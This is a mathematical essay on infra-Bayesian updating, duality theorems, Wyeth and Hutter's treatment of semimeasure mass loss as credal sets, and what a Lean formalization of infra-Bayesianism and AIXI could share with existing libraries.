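Suppose an agent considers two distributions on three outcomes, p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and all their mixtures. It learns that outcome 3, which would have had utility 1, did not occur. It now wants to evaluate the function that is 1 on outcome 1 and 0 on outcome 2. The worst case over all the mixtures occurs at p or q, so it only needs to check those two.

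One method is to condition each distribution separately. That turns p into (0.625, 0.375) and q into (0.4, 0.6), so (1, 0) has a worst-case value of 0.4.

The infra-Bayesian update removes the mass at outcome 3 but adds the utility of that mass to the constant:

- p becomes ((0.5, 0.3), 0.2).
- q becomes ((0.2, 0.3), 0.5).

Both pairs value (1, 0) at 0.7. The worst-case value is 0.2 for the function 0 and 1 for the function 1, so after normalization (1, 0) is worth

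(0.7 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.625.

The higher value keeps the agent consistent with its plans. Suppose it could choose a safe option with utility 0.5 at both remaining outcomes. Before the observation, the risky option has utilities (1, 0, 1) and a worst-case expected utility of 0.7, while the safe one has utilities (0.5, 0.5, 1) and a worst-case expected utility of 0.6, so the agent plans to take the risk. If it then conditions p and q separately, the risky option's value is 0.4 and the safe one's is 0.5, so it abandons the plan. Under the infra-Bayesian update, the values are 0.625 and 0.5, so it keeps the plan. This update always preserves the ranking of options, because the new value of a function is its old value, with the utility at outcome 3 filled in, minus a fixed number and divided by a fixed positive number.

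In this example the updated agent is almost an ordinary Bayesian. The normalized pairs are ((0.625, 0.375), 0) and ((0.25, 0.375), 0.375). The second equals the first plus the sa-measure ((−0.375, 0), 0.375), so upper completion would have added the second pair anyway. The distribution q differs from p only by moving mass from outcome 1 to outcome 3, where utility is already at its maximum, so q is never worse than p. If outcome 3 had utility 0 instead, p would never be worse than q, and (1, 0) would have value 0.4.

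The constant becomes necessary if outcome 3 has utility 0.5. The normalized pairs are then ((10/13, 6/13), 0) and ((4/13, 6/13), 3/13). The first gives the lower value when f₁ is below 1/2, and the second when f₁ is above it. Both give the constant function 1/2 a value of 8/13, or about 0.615. Any set of probability distributions would give it exactly 1/2, so no credal set can represent the agent's beliefs after this update.

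The general rule also covers uncertain evidence. Let L(x) be the probability of the observation if the outcome is x, and let g(x) be the utility if the observation does not occur. With h for the old worst-case value, the new value of f is

[h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

For a single probability distribution, g cancels and this is Bayes' rule. L has to be continuous because h is defined only on continuous functions. We can still update on the first bits of an infinite sequence, since, for example, the function that is 1 on sequences beginning with 011 and 0 elsewhere is continuous.

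### The newer vocabulary

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later sequence of posts, starts with credal sets and introduces more general objects only in its fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. That part defines a contribution on a finite set X as an assignment of non-negative numbers, summing to at most 1, to the outcomes in X. A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains 0 and is downward closed, meaning that if it contains θ, it also contains every contribution that is at most θ at every outcome. The newer posts use losses, and the value of a loss L under a supracontribution is the largest expected value of L over the set.

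To translate, let f = 1 − L be the utility. For a contribution θ with total mass θ(X),

1 − θ(L) = θ(f) + (1 − θ(X)).

The contribution θ thus corresponds to the a-measure (θ, 1 − θ(X)), whose constant is the missing mass.

| Original posts | Newer posts |
|---|---|
| Crisp infradistribution | Credal set |
| A-measure whose mass and constant add up to 1 | Contribution |
| Smallest expected utility | Largest expected loss |
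| Upper completion | Downward closure |
| Belief function | Law |

In the example with utility 1 at outcome 3, the loss there is 0, so the update before normalization deletes the third number. This leaves the contributions (0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.3). The second lies below the first, so the downward closure of the first contains it.

The translation doesn't cover every infradistribution. Doubling a loss doubles its value under any supracontribution. After the update with utility 0.5 at outcome 3, a constant loss of 1/2 has value 5/13 and a constant loss of 1 has value 1, so no supracontribution matches the updated infradistribution. A Lean project that formalized only the newer objects would have to widen its definitions to prove theorems about updating in general.

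*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* interprets missing mass as the probability of a logical contradiction. Its maps from histories to contributions are called "semi-environments", after semimeasures. One application is counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. On a loss scale where gaining $10,000 is 0 and losing $100 is 1, getting nothing is about 0.99.

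An agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.5 if the predictor expected it to pay. If the predictor expected it to refuse, heads leads to a contradiction, so half of the mass goes missing and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The agent's worst case is therefore 0.5. An agent that would refuse has an expected loss of 0.99 if the predictor expected it to refuse and 0 otherwise, so its worst case is 0.99. Paying is better because its worst-case loss is lower. False predictions don't determine the worst case here because a contradiction contributes no loss.

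### Convex sets and concave functionals

Infra-Bayesian texts use two theorems that both go by the name of duality. Legendre–Fenchel duality matches infradistributions with the functions h that give their worst-case values. If H is an infradistribution, then h(f) = E_H(f) is monotone, uniformly continuous and concave, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. (Concave means that a mixture of two functions is worth at least the same mixture of their values.) Appel and Kosoy prove that, conversely, every such h on the functions between 0 and 1 comes from exactly one infradistribution,

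H = {(m, b) : m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f}.

Probability distributions are the special case in which h is linear.

The main step is to show that H contains every pair that satisfies all these inequalities. Suppose some pair (m₀, b₀) lies outside H. Since H is closed and convex, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a continuous linear functional whose value at (m₀, b₀) is below its values on H by a fixed margin. Every such functional has the form m(F) + cb, for a continuous function F and a number c. It must be non-negative on every sa-measure. Otherwise, since H is upper-complete, repeatedly adding an sa-measure with a negative value to a member of H would lower the functional's value on H without limit. Applying this to a point mass at x with constant 0 gives F(x) ≥ 0, and applying it to a negative point mass at x with constant 1 gives F(x) ≤ c. If c were 0, F would be 0 too, and the functional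 could not separate (m₀, b₀) from H. Dividing by c therefore gives a function f between 0 and 1 with m₀(f) + b₀ < h(f), so (m₀, b₀) violates one of the inequalities.

For example, the distributions on two outcomes that give outcome 1 a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 form a convex set. A distribution that gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.1 is outside this set. The function (1, 0) separates it from the set, because the function's expected value is 0.1 under that distribution and at least 0.2 under every member of the set.

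The argument depends on the weak topology, in which measures converge if the integral of every bounded continuous function against them converges. Under total variation distance, a stricter notion of closeness, some continuous linear functionals cannot be written as integration against a continuous f, and the functional obtained from Hahn–Banach might be one of those.

Mathlib already has Hahn–Banach separation theorems. A project could also start by defining an infradistribution as a functional h and leave the sets for later, which makes many operations simpler. To mix infradistributions, for instance, one takes weighted sums of their values, whereas with sets one has to choose a pair from each set and then check the conditions again.

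### Transport costs and price functions

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality equates two ways of computing the distance between probability distributions μ and ν. A coupling of μ and ν is a distribution on pairs (x, y) in which x has distribution μ and y has distribution ν. The theorem states that

sup over 1-Lipschitz f of (μ(f) − ν(f)) = inf over couplings of the expected distance between x and y.

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. Wild, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality beyond Hausdorff and Kantorovich*, explain the two sides in terms of moving goods. A coupling is a transport plan, and the infimum is the lowest cost. The function f gives the price at each place, and the supremum is the most a trader could earn from the price differences, as long as no difference exceeds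 the cost of the trip.

Let X have two points, 0 and 1, at distance 1, and let μ = (2/3, 1/3) and ν = (1/3, 2/3). The optimal plan for transporting μ to ν moves 1/3 of the mass from 0 to 1, so its total mass times distance is 1/3. Another plan moves all the mass at 0 to 1 and all the mass at 1 to 0, for a total of 1. The function f with f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0 has expectation 2/3 under μ and 1/3 under ν. The difference is 1/3, which equals the total for the optimal plan.

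Half of the theorem is easy. For any coupling and any 1-Lipschitz f, the difference μ(f) − ν(f) is the expected value of f(x) − f(y), which is at most the expected distance between x and y. The hard half is to show that some choice of f and coupling brings these two quantities arbitrarily close. This depends on how one averages the distances. Wild and colleagues use the same two distributions to show that it can fail for the root mean square distance. The minimum over couplings is then 1/√3, or about 0.58, while the corresponding formula in terms of f gives at most 1/3.

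This theorem equates two formulas for a distance, while Legendre–Fenchel duality recovers a set from its worst-case values. Separation arguments can prove both, but a library that contains one still needs a proof of the other.

### Which duality the proofs use

Infra-Bayesianism uses Legendre–Fenchel duality throughout. The name Kantorovich–Rubinstein also appears often in the basic proofs, but it refers to a metric, and the proofs do not use the duality of the same name. Under this metric, the distance between two measures is the supremum of the difference between their integrals of f, over all 1-Lipschitz functions f with values between −1 and 1. The bound on f is needed because a-measures can differ in total mass. If one measure has total mass 1 and another 0.8, the integrals of the constant function 1,000 differ by 200, and larger constants give larger differences, so without the bound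 the distance would be infinite. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality as usually stated does not apply to these two measures, because measures with different total masses have no coupling.

The theory needs a lemma stating that m(f) changes continuously with the probability distribution m for every continuous f. If f is 1-Lipschitz with values between 0 and 1, this follows from the definition of the metric. If f has a larger Lipschitz constant K, one divides f by K. Any other continuous f on a compact space is within ε/3 of some Lipschitz function, so the result follows from the triangle inequality. Since m(f) is continuous in m and a credal set on a compact space is compact, some distribution in the set attains the worst case.

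Another proof that uses no coupling shows that small changes in an agent's policy have small effects. Let the distance between two infinite histories be γᵗ, where t is the time of their first difference and 0 < γ < 1. If two policies agree for the first T steps, then in any given environment they give the same probability to each possible beginning of length T. A 1-Lipschitz function varies by at most γᵀ among histories that share such a beginning, so its expected values under the two policies differ by at most γᵀ. For γ = 0.9 and T = 50, that is about 0.005.

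Both proofs treat convergence in the metric as equivalent to weak convergence, which is correct for non-negative measures on these spaces but not for signed ones. On the interval from 0 to 1, let mₙ have mass n at 1/n² and mass −n at 0. The integral of any 1-Lipschitz function against mₙ has absolute value at most n · 1/n² = 1/n, so mₙ tends to 0 in the metric. But the integral of the continuous function √x is always n · 1/n = 1, so mₙ does not converge weakly to 0. Appel replaced the metric in the first technical post with weak convergence for this reason.

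Bounding a distance from above requires only the easy half of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, because any transport plan gives an upper bound. A proof would need the hard half if it started from a small distance and had to construct a transport plan.

The price formula also connects the two descriptions of a credal set. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the farthest that any member of either set lies from the other set. Suppose one credal set gives outcome 1 a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, another gives it between 0.3 and 0.9, and the two outcomes are at distance 1. The distance between the sets is then 0.4, the gap between 0.5 and 0.9. Wild and colleagues prove that for convex sets this distance equals the largest difference between the sets' best-case expectations of a price function f. In the example, the function (1, 0) has best cases of 0.5 and 0.9, which differ by 0.4. Replacing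 f by 1 − f gives the same result for worst cases. The wider result requires convexity. The pair {0.2, 0.8} and the interval between them have the same best and worst cases, but the distance between these sets is 0.3 because 0.5 is that far from the pair.

### What carries over from universal induction

If the universal-induction library disappeared, nobody would have to rewrite any of the definitions, the update rule or the two dualities. The mixture inequality does hold for infradistributions. Let h be the mixture of h₁, h₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …. For any f between 0 and 1,

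h(f) = w₁h₁(f) + w₂h₂(f) + … ≥ wᵢhᵢ(f),

because monotonicity and normalization make every hᵢ(f) at least 0. The proof is again the general fact about sums in Mathlib. In the later version of the theory, f may be negative and the inequality can fail. If two infradistributions with weight 1/2 value f at 0.2 and −1, the mixture values it at −0.4, which is less than half of 0.2.

The inequality leads directly to the ten-bit bound on log loss for a single measure, but not for a credal set. Suppose the true source μ belongs to the credal set of hypothesis i, and let hᵢ(x) be the worst-case probability of the string x. The mixture gives x at least wᵢhᵢ(x), but hᵢ(x) may be far smaller than μ(x), so the mixture need not give x any fixed fraction of μ(x).

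Suppose the only hypothesis has weight 1 and requires only that each bit be a 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the true probability is always 0.6, the source gives n ones a probability of 0.6ⁿ, while the worst case is 0.4ⁿ. A predictor that used worst-case values would lose about 0.585 bits more than the true source on every 1, so its excess loss would grow without limit, although a weight of 1 gives a bound of −log₂ 1 = 0. It would still satisfy the bound relative to the worst-case values, but they are a poor standard because even a fair coin gives every string of length n a probability of 0.5ⁿ, and no worst-case value is higher than 0.4ⁿ.

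Infra-Bayesian learning theory uses the mixture inequality for regret instead. A law assigns to each policy a credal set over possible histories. The regret of a policy under a law is its worst-case expected loss minus the lowest worst-case expected loss that any policy could achieve, so it is never negative. If the weighted sum of a policy's regrets over all laws is ε, its regret under law i is therefore at most ε/wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of that law. A countable collection of laws is learnable if some family of policies has regrets that tend to 0 under every law as the agent becomes more patient. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses the bound to prove that if the prior gives each law in a learnable collection a positive weight, any family of policies that is optimal for the prior also learns every law.

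To prove this, choose N so that the weights of all laws after the first N add up to less than ε/2. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so these later laws contribute less than ε/2 to the weighted regret of the family that learns. For a sufficiently patient agent, the first N laws also contribute less than ε/2. The optimal policies have a weighted regret no higher than that family's, so dividing by wᵢ shows that their regret under law i is less than ε/wᵢ.

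The guarantee is much weaker than a bound in bits. For a law with weight 1/1024, it allows a regret of up to 1,024ε, which is informative only if ε is below about 0.001, whereas the extra log loss is at most ten bits.

The update rule for mixtures also resembles Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the difference between the values that hypothesis assigns to two functions. One function is 1 where the observation holds and the other is 0 there, and both equal g elsewhere. This difference is the probability of the observation when the hypothesis is a probability distribution, but for an infradistribution it depends on g and measures how much the agent's value can still vary with what happens if the observation holds. A theorem about updating ordinary measures would not cover infradistributions, so only the proof idea carries over.

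Kosoy has suggested one way to obtain a prior over laws: starting from a simplicity prior over detailed hypotheses and replacing each hypothesis with a more tractable law that leaves some details open. A formal version could import prefix complexity and the Kraft inequality from Milovanov's library to define the weights, but it would also need finite descriptions of the laws. The general theory works with any prior, not only a simplicity prior.

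### Formal transport theory and the convex powerdomain

Miller (2026), in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, already gives a Lean proof of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which was needed for a theorem about systems of interacting particles. Miller chose the definitions and the strategy, and an AI system wrote the Lean code. The duality is proved on any Polish space, for probability measures with a finite expected distance from a fixed point. It was not in Mathlib 4.29.1, the version Miller used. The hard half of the duality is a theorem about distributions on finitely many points. After two other approaches failed, the AI system proved this theorem from Farkas' lemma, a separation theorem for cones that is in Mathlib.

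The general material on transport makes up 49 of the project's 299 declarations. It compiles with Mathlib alone, so another project could import it without the particle physics. But it has the wrong emphasis for infra-Bayesianism. The infra-Bayesian proofs above can do without the duality, but they use the theorem that the transport distance describes weak convergence, in the form for their own metric. Miller at first expected to need that theorem too, but left it out because one easy inequality was enough. A formalization of infra-Bayesianism could also avoid the metric and work with weak convergence directly.

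Miller's experience also shows how a wrong definition can go unnoticed. An early definition of a solution tested candidates only against functions that are analytic and vanish outside a bounded region. The only such function is 0, so every candidate passed, and Lean accepted the resulting theorems. An infra-Bayesian project could make a similar mistake by combining the two versions of the theory. If H is upper-complete in the original, signed sense and f exceeds 1 at some point x, adding larger and larger multiples of a negative unit point mass at x with constant term 1 drives the value of f to −∞. If the definition also required a finite value for every bounded f, no infradistribution would exist, and any statement about all infradistributions would be vacuously true.

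The existence of an optimal transport plan is a separate theorem. Morrison's *Monge–Kantorovich existence theorem* poses it as a problem for the lean-eval benchmark, for Polish spaces and any continuous non-negative cost. ByteDance's Seed Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle solved it on June 2, 2026, and Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover solved it a day later. In the suggested proof, the couplings form a nonempty compact set, and the cost is lower semicontinuous (it cannot jump up in the limit), so it attains its minimum. The proof that a credal set contains a worst-case distribution has the same structure, with a continuous function in place of the cost. Morrison notes that Mathlib has weak convergence and the compactness results for this kind of argument, but no general definitions of couplings or transport costs.

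The closest formal relative of a credal set comes from the study of programming languages. Reservoir's *Lean Formalization of the Convex Powerdomain* describes a library for programs that make both random choices and nondeterministic ones, which the program leaves open. The meaning of such a program is a set of probability distributions that is nonempty, convex, closed and up-closed. Convexity lets programs be chained together properly, closure ensures that increasing sequences of sets have limits, and up-closure makes the ordering of the sets well defined. The library includes a proof that the sets form a monad, so the result of one step can be fed into the next and the grouping of the steps doesn't matter.

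Infra-Bayesian decision processes require the same kind of chaining, because each state and action leads to a credal set of next states. The library could serve as a model for that part of the theory, or as a shared foundation after some generalization. But its order is the reverse of the order on supracontributions. The library's construction suits total correctness, which counts a program that never halts as a failure. Moving probability from "never halts" to some result cannot make the worst case worse, so the sets are closed upward. In a supracontribution, missing mass carries no loss, so the sets are closed downward. The library's sets also contain only distributions, without the separate constant that an infra-Bayesian agent needs when it updates.

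## Reading a semimeasure as a set of probability distributions

Universal induction also loses probability when a program stops producing output. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose treating the lost probability as ignorance about how the sequence continues, which turns a semimeasure into a credal set. This is the strongest mathematical link so far between universal induction and imprecise probability, the field that credal sets come from.

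### From missing mass to a credal set

Their example is a semimeasure ν with ν(ε) = 1 and ν(x) = 2^(−n−1) for every string x of n ≥ 1 bits. Since ν(0) = ν(1) = 1/4, half of the mass is lost at the first bit, and none is lost after that.

A semimeasure has values only on strings, but an expected utility may depend on a whole infinite sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure with ν(ε) = 1 comes from exactly one probability measure P on the set of all finite and infinite strings. P gives each finite string x the semimeasure loss at x, which is the probability that the sequence stops right after x. Then ν(x) is the probability that the sequence, finite or infinite, begins with x. In the example, P gives 1/2 to the empty string and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the infinite sequences. (If ν(ε) is below 1, one can raise it to 1 and count the difference as lost at the start.)

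The proof uses Carathéodory's extension theorem. A Lean project could simplify this by adding an "end" symbol to the alphabet that repeats forever once it appears. Finite strings then become infinite sequences, the loss at x becomes the probability that "end" follows x, and the semimeasure inequality becomes an equation. The remaining step is the standard construction of a measure on sequences from its values on strings, which belongs in a general library.

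Wyeth and Hutter then extend ν to sets S of infinite sequences:

ν(S) = P(S) + the sum of P(x) over all finite x whose infinite extensions all lie in S.

Lost mass therefore counts toward S only if every continuation is in S. In the example, ν(S) is half the uniform probability of S, unless S is the set of all sequences, in which case ν(S) is 1.

The core of ν is the set of probability measures p on infinite sequences with p(S) ≥ ν(S) for every S. Distributing the mass lost at each x in any way over the infinite sequences that extend x gives a member of the core. In the example, members of the core can assign any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 to a first bit of 0.

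For a finite alphabet, it is enough to check the inequality on strings, so p is in the core exactly when p(x) ≥ ν(x) for every x. This makes it easy to see that the core is convex and closed, and hence a credal set in the infra-Bayesian sense. It also means that every member of the core dominates ν with constant 1. If ν is a universal mixture that gives νᵢ the weight wᵢ, then

p(x) ≥ ν(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x),

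so every member p inherits the bound of −log₂ wᵢ on excess log loss. However one fills in the missing mass, the ten-bit guarantee survives.

### The Choquet integral

The expected value of a non-negative function f under a probability measure is the integral, over all b ≥ 0, of the probability that f is at least b. The Choquet integral applies the same formula to values that don't add up like probabilities:

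∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db.

Suppose that f depends only on the first bit, with f(0) = 0.2 and f(1) = 0.8. Then ν(f ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 0.2, 1/4 for b between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0 beyond that, so the integral is 0.2 + 0.6/4 = 0.35. For any non-negative function of the first bit, the result is

f(0)/4 + f(1)/4 + min(f)/2.

The lost half of the probability is multiplied by the lower of the two values. The result equals the worst-case expectation over the core, which occurs here when the first bit is 0 with probability 3/4: 0.75 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.35.

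Wyeth and Hutter get the general equality from a 1995 theorem by Gilboa and Schmeidler, but these semimeasures also have a short direct proof. Let g(x) be the infimum of f over all infinite extensions of the finite string x, and let g = f on infinite sequences. By the definition of ν on sets, ν(f ≥ b) = P(g ≥ b), so the Choquet integral of f is the ordinary expected value of g under P. Every p in the core satisfies p(f ≥ b) ≥ ν(f ≥ b), so the expected value of f under p is at least the Choquet integral. For any δ > 0, moving the mass lost at each x to a single infinite extension of x where f is within δ of g(x) gives a p in the core whose expected value is within δ of the integral.

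A formal version would have to be careful with the word "minimum", because the worst case may be an infimum that no member of the core attains. For example, suppose all the mass disappears at the start, and let f be 1/n if the first 1 is at position n, and 1 if the sequence has no 1s. The Choquet integral is 0, but f is positive everywhere, so its expected value is positive under every countably additive probability measure. Probability measures in Mathlib are countably additive. If f is continuous, this problem doesn't arise, because f attains its minimum on the extensions of each x.

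### Death, ignorance and contradiction

The usual interpretation in the literature on AIXI is that lost mass is the agent's chance of dying, after which it receives no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. They also discuss Solomonoff's normalization, which divides the predictions for the next symbol by their sum so that they add up to 1. And infra-Bayesians treat missing mass as a logical contradiction that carries no loss. With f(0) = 0.2 and f(1) = 0.8, the four treatments give four different values:

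| Treatment of the lost half | What it adds to f(0)/4 + f(1)/4 | Value of f |
|---|---|---|
| Death with reward 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ignorance, worst case over the core | min(f)/2 | 0.35 |
| Normalization | f(0)/4 + f(1)/4 | 0.50 |
| Contradiction without loss | 1/2 | 0.75 |

The death and ignorance interpretations agree here exactly when min(f) = 0. For sums of discounted rewards, Wyeth and Hutter prove that they agree whenever the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0. The worst continuation of a history then has reward 0 at every later step, which is also what a dead agent gets.

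If 0 is not a possible reward, the difference can change what the agent does. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 pays a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the payment. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If lost mass is death, always taking action 2 is worth

2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

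so the safe policy is better. Under the Choquet integral, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. The expected reward at step t is therefore 1 + 2⁻ᵗ, and always taking action 2 is worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. The agent now prefers the dangerous action.

Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. If every reward is negative, an agent that equates lost mass with death has a reason to seek death, because dying stops the negative rewards. Under the worst-case treatment, the agent assumes that lost mass leads to the worst possible continuation, so it never has a reason to seek it.

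The worst-case treatment is also easier to compute. For a function of the first bit, the Choquet integral equals

min(f)·ν(ε) + (f(0) − min(f))·ν(0) + (f(1) − min(f))·ν(1).

No coefficient is negative, so approximating ν from below also approximates the integral from below. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for every continuous utility function that a program can itself approximate from below. The result can fail if finite histories have arbitrary utilities. For example, if stopping at the start has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0, the expected utility is ν(ε) − ν(0) − ν(1), which decreases as the approximations of ν(0) and ν(1) increase. Approximating from below is a modest practical gain, because the known method for approximating AIXI requires only estimates that eventually converge.

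### Where the translation stops

Every semimeasure of this kind has a core, but many credal sets are not the core of any semimeasure. One example, on an alphabet of three symbols a, b and c, is the credal set of distributions (t, 1/2, 1/2 − t) for the first symbol, with t between 0 and 1/2. If this set were a core, any missing mass could go entirely to b or entirely to the other symbols, so the probability of b would vary. But the probability of b is always 1/2, so no mass can be missing. The core would then contain only one distribution for the first symbol, while the credal set contains many.

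A different encoding solves the problem in this case. Write b as 1, a as 00 and c as 01, and let half of the mass go missing after the initial 0. The missing mass can then go only to a and c, as required. But no encoding works for the distributions (t, t, 1 − 2t), in which two outcomes have the same unknown probability. Wherever mass is missing, some of it can be moved from one outcome to another within the core without changing the third, but any change in t changes all three probabilities. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses often contain constraints of this sort, so a library of semimeasures could not replace a library of credal sets.

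Lost mass also differs from the constant in an a-measure, which can represent the utility of outcomes the agent has already ruled out. No single a-measure with mass 1/4 on each first bit can give every function f the value f(0)/4 + f(1)/4 + min(f)/2. Its constant would have to be 0 when f is 0 everywhere and 1/2 when f is 1 everywhere, but an a-measure has only one constant. Representing the core requires a set of a-measures, all with constant 0.

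Contributions, the infra-Bayesian distributions with missing mass, are more closely related to semimeasures. A commenter on *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* notes that its semi-environments seem to be the same objects as the semimeasures that AIXI uses for environments. The two theories could perhaps share that definition. But the commenter adds that treating lost mass as a contradiction with no loss assumes the best case, whereas the core assumes the worst case, so theorems about expected values would not carry over.

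Wyeth and Hutter's construction also differs from infra-Bayesianism in how it treats actions. They first combine the agent's policy with the environment into a semimeasure on whole histories, and then take its core. Histories include actions, so once mass is lost, the worst case covers the agent's later actions too. Suppose the environment loses all its mass at the start, and utility is 1 if the agent's second action is "right" and 0 otherwise. Every policy then has value 0, even one that always goes right. An infra-Bayesian law keeps the policy fixed and varies only the environment, so it gives that policy the value 1. To connect the two theories formally, one should fill in the environment's missing mass before adding the policy. The order makes no difference when utility is a sum of rewards and the environment can always give the lowest reward.

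The paper itself raises a more basic reservation, that viewing semimeasures as imprecise probabilities "does not inherently justify pessimism in the face of ignorance", and suggests looking for a well-justified normalization instead. Infra-Bayesians use the worst case because it gives them a guarantee that holds for every environment in the set. But a program that hangs gives no reason to expect the sequence to continue badly.

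Results about prediction also favor normalization. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider sequences in which an adversary chooses every odd bit and each even bit copies the bit before it. On some of these sequences, the universal semimeasure never becomes reliably confident of the copied bits. The normalized version does, and it also learns any other computable rule for selected bits. An agent that used the worst case over the core would give the correct bit at most its unnormalized probability, so it would also fail to learn the copying rule on those sequences.

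### Why an optimal policy exists

An agent that maximizes expected utility may have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first takes action 1 at time t, and nothing if it never does. Acting one step later always earns more, so no policy is optimal. Both AIXI and infra-Bayesianism exclude such cases by assuming continuity, which together with compactness implies that an optimal policy exists.

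For AIXI, the argument comes from Lattimore and Hutter's *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013). The distance between two policies is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the first step at which they differ. With finitely many actions and observations, and rewards determined by the history, there are finitely many ways to act up to any given step, so finitely many balls of any fixed radius cover the space of policies. Every Cauchy sequence of policies settles on an action at each history and therefore has a limit, so the space is compact. If two policies agree for a long time, their values are close, because later rewards contribute little. The value is therefore continuous and has a maximum. Wyeth and Hutter use a similar argument for any continuous utility function.

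The proof in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* has the same outline, but the value of a policy is a worst case over a credal set that changes with the policy. It first shows that the credal set varies continuously with the policy in the Hausdorff distance. Then, using a worst-case distribution for each policy in a convergent sequence, it shows that the worst-case losses converge to the worst-case loss of the limiting policy. With a prior over laws, the agent minimizes the average of these worst-case losses.

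A single lemma could replace much of both arguments. It generalizes the earlier bound of γᵀ for policies that agree for the first T steps. Let D(T) be the largest difference in utility between any two histories that agree for the first T steps. By the same argument, the expected utilities of two policies that agree for those steps differ by at most D(T) in any environment. This bound doesn't depend on the environment, so it also holds for the worst case over any set of environments and for an average over a prior. If utility is continuous on a compact space of histories, D(T) tends to 0. For rewards between 0 and 1 with weights 2⁻ᵗ, D(T) is at most 2⁻ᵀ, which is below 0.001 after ten steps.

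| Step | AIXI | Infra-Bayesianism | What the two could share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The space of policies is compact | Finite covers and limits | Tychonoff's theorem | Compactness of products of finite sets |
| Similar policies have similar values | One environment or mixture | Every environment in a set | The bound D(T) |
| The worst case is continuous | Not needed for ordinary expected utility | Convergence of credal sets | The same bound, since it is uniform |
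| A best policy exists | Extreme value theorem | Extreme value theorem | Mathlib |

The definitions would need some adjustment, because Lattimore and Hutter define a policy on every history, while the infra-Bayesian version leaves it undefined on histories that the policy rules out. A shared library could define policies on every history, but it would then count some equivalent policies as different.

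Wyeth and Hutter define continuity correctly for utilities on finite and infinite histories, but then attribute it to a topology whose basic open sets each consist of a string and all its extensions. In that topology, the only open set that contains the empty string is the whole space, so every continuous real-valued function is constant. A Lean project that copied this topology could prove that optimal policies exist, but only for constant utility functions. Making each finite string an open set by itself fixes this, and the space is still compact, as the version with an "end" symbol shows.

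None of these steps uses the universal mixture, a universal machine or approximation from below, and neither existence proof depends on the universal-induction library.

### AIXI variants and regret bounds

The universal mixture becomes necessary when the agent has to be AIXI in particular. An environment for AIXI is a chronological semimeasure, a function ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) that gives the probability of the percepts e₁…eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. (A percept is an observation together with a reward.) For all actions, it satisfies

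Σₑ ν(e₁…eₜe ‖ a₁…aₜaₜ₊₁) ≤ ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

AIXI's prior is the mixture of all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures, with weights such as 2^(−K(ν)). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

A project to formalize AIXI could not use the ordinary universal semimeasure from Milovanov's library in place of the chronological one, because a chronological semimeasure is not in general a semimeasure on histories. For example, in an environment that copies each of two possible actions back to the agent, the values of the two possible first histories add up to 2. Wyeth and Hutter show that an environment derived from the ordinary universal semimeasure on sequences of actions and percepts doesn't dominate AIXI's mixture. For some sequences of actions, the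 probability that the derived environment gives to correct copying tends to 0, while the probability that AIXI's mixture gives stays above a fixed positive number.

The existence of a universal chronological semimeasure is therefore a separate theorem. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) uses a version for "online semimeasures", which also predict some symbols given the others. In this version, one lower semicomputable online semimeasure dominates all the other lower semicomputable ones. The paper lists AIXI as an application. The theorem can be imported after it is generalized, and this would save much more work than anything in infra-Bayesianism, because the proof deals with actual programs.

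Recent variants of AIXI would benefit too. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses the mixture of all lower semicomputable environments and hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls below a threshold. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a mixture over predictors of future reward instead of environments, so the mixture lemma carries over but the list must contain these predictors. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the agent also predicts its own actions, and its hypotheses are whole universes that contain it. The programs for these universes can consult a reflective oracle, so a formal version would need a new list of programs for machines with such an oracle.

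Each project also has to decide how to treat missing mass. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) avoids this decision by using normalized models. It states that an extension to AIXI would have to specify the class of semimeasures and how to treat termination or missing mass.

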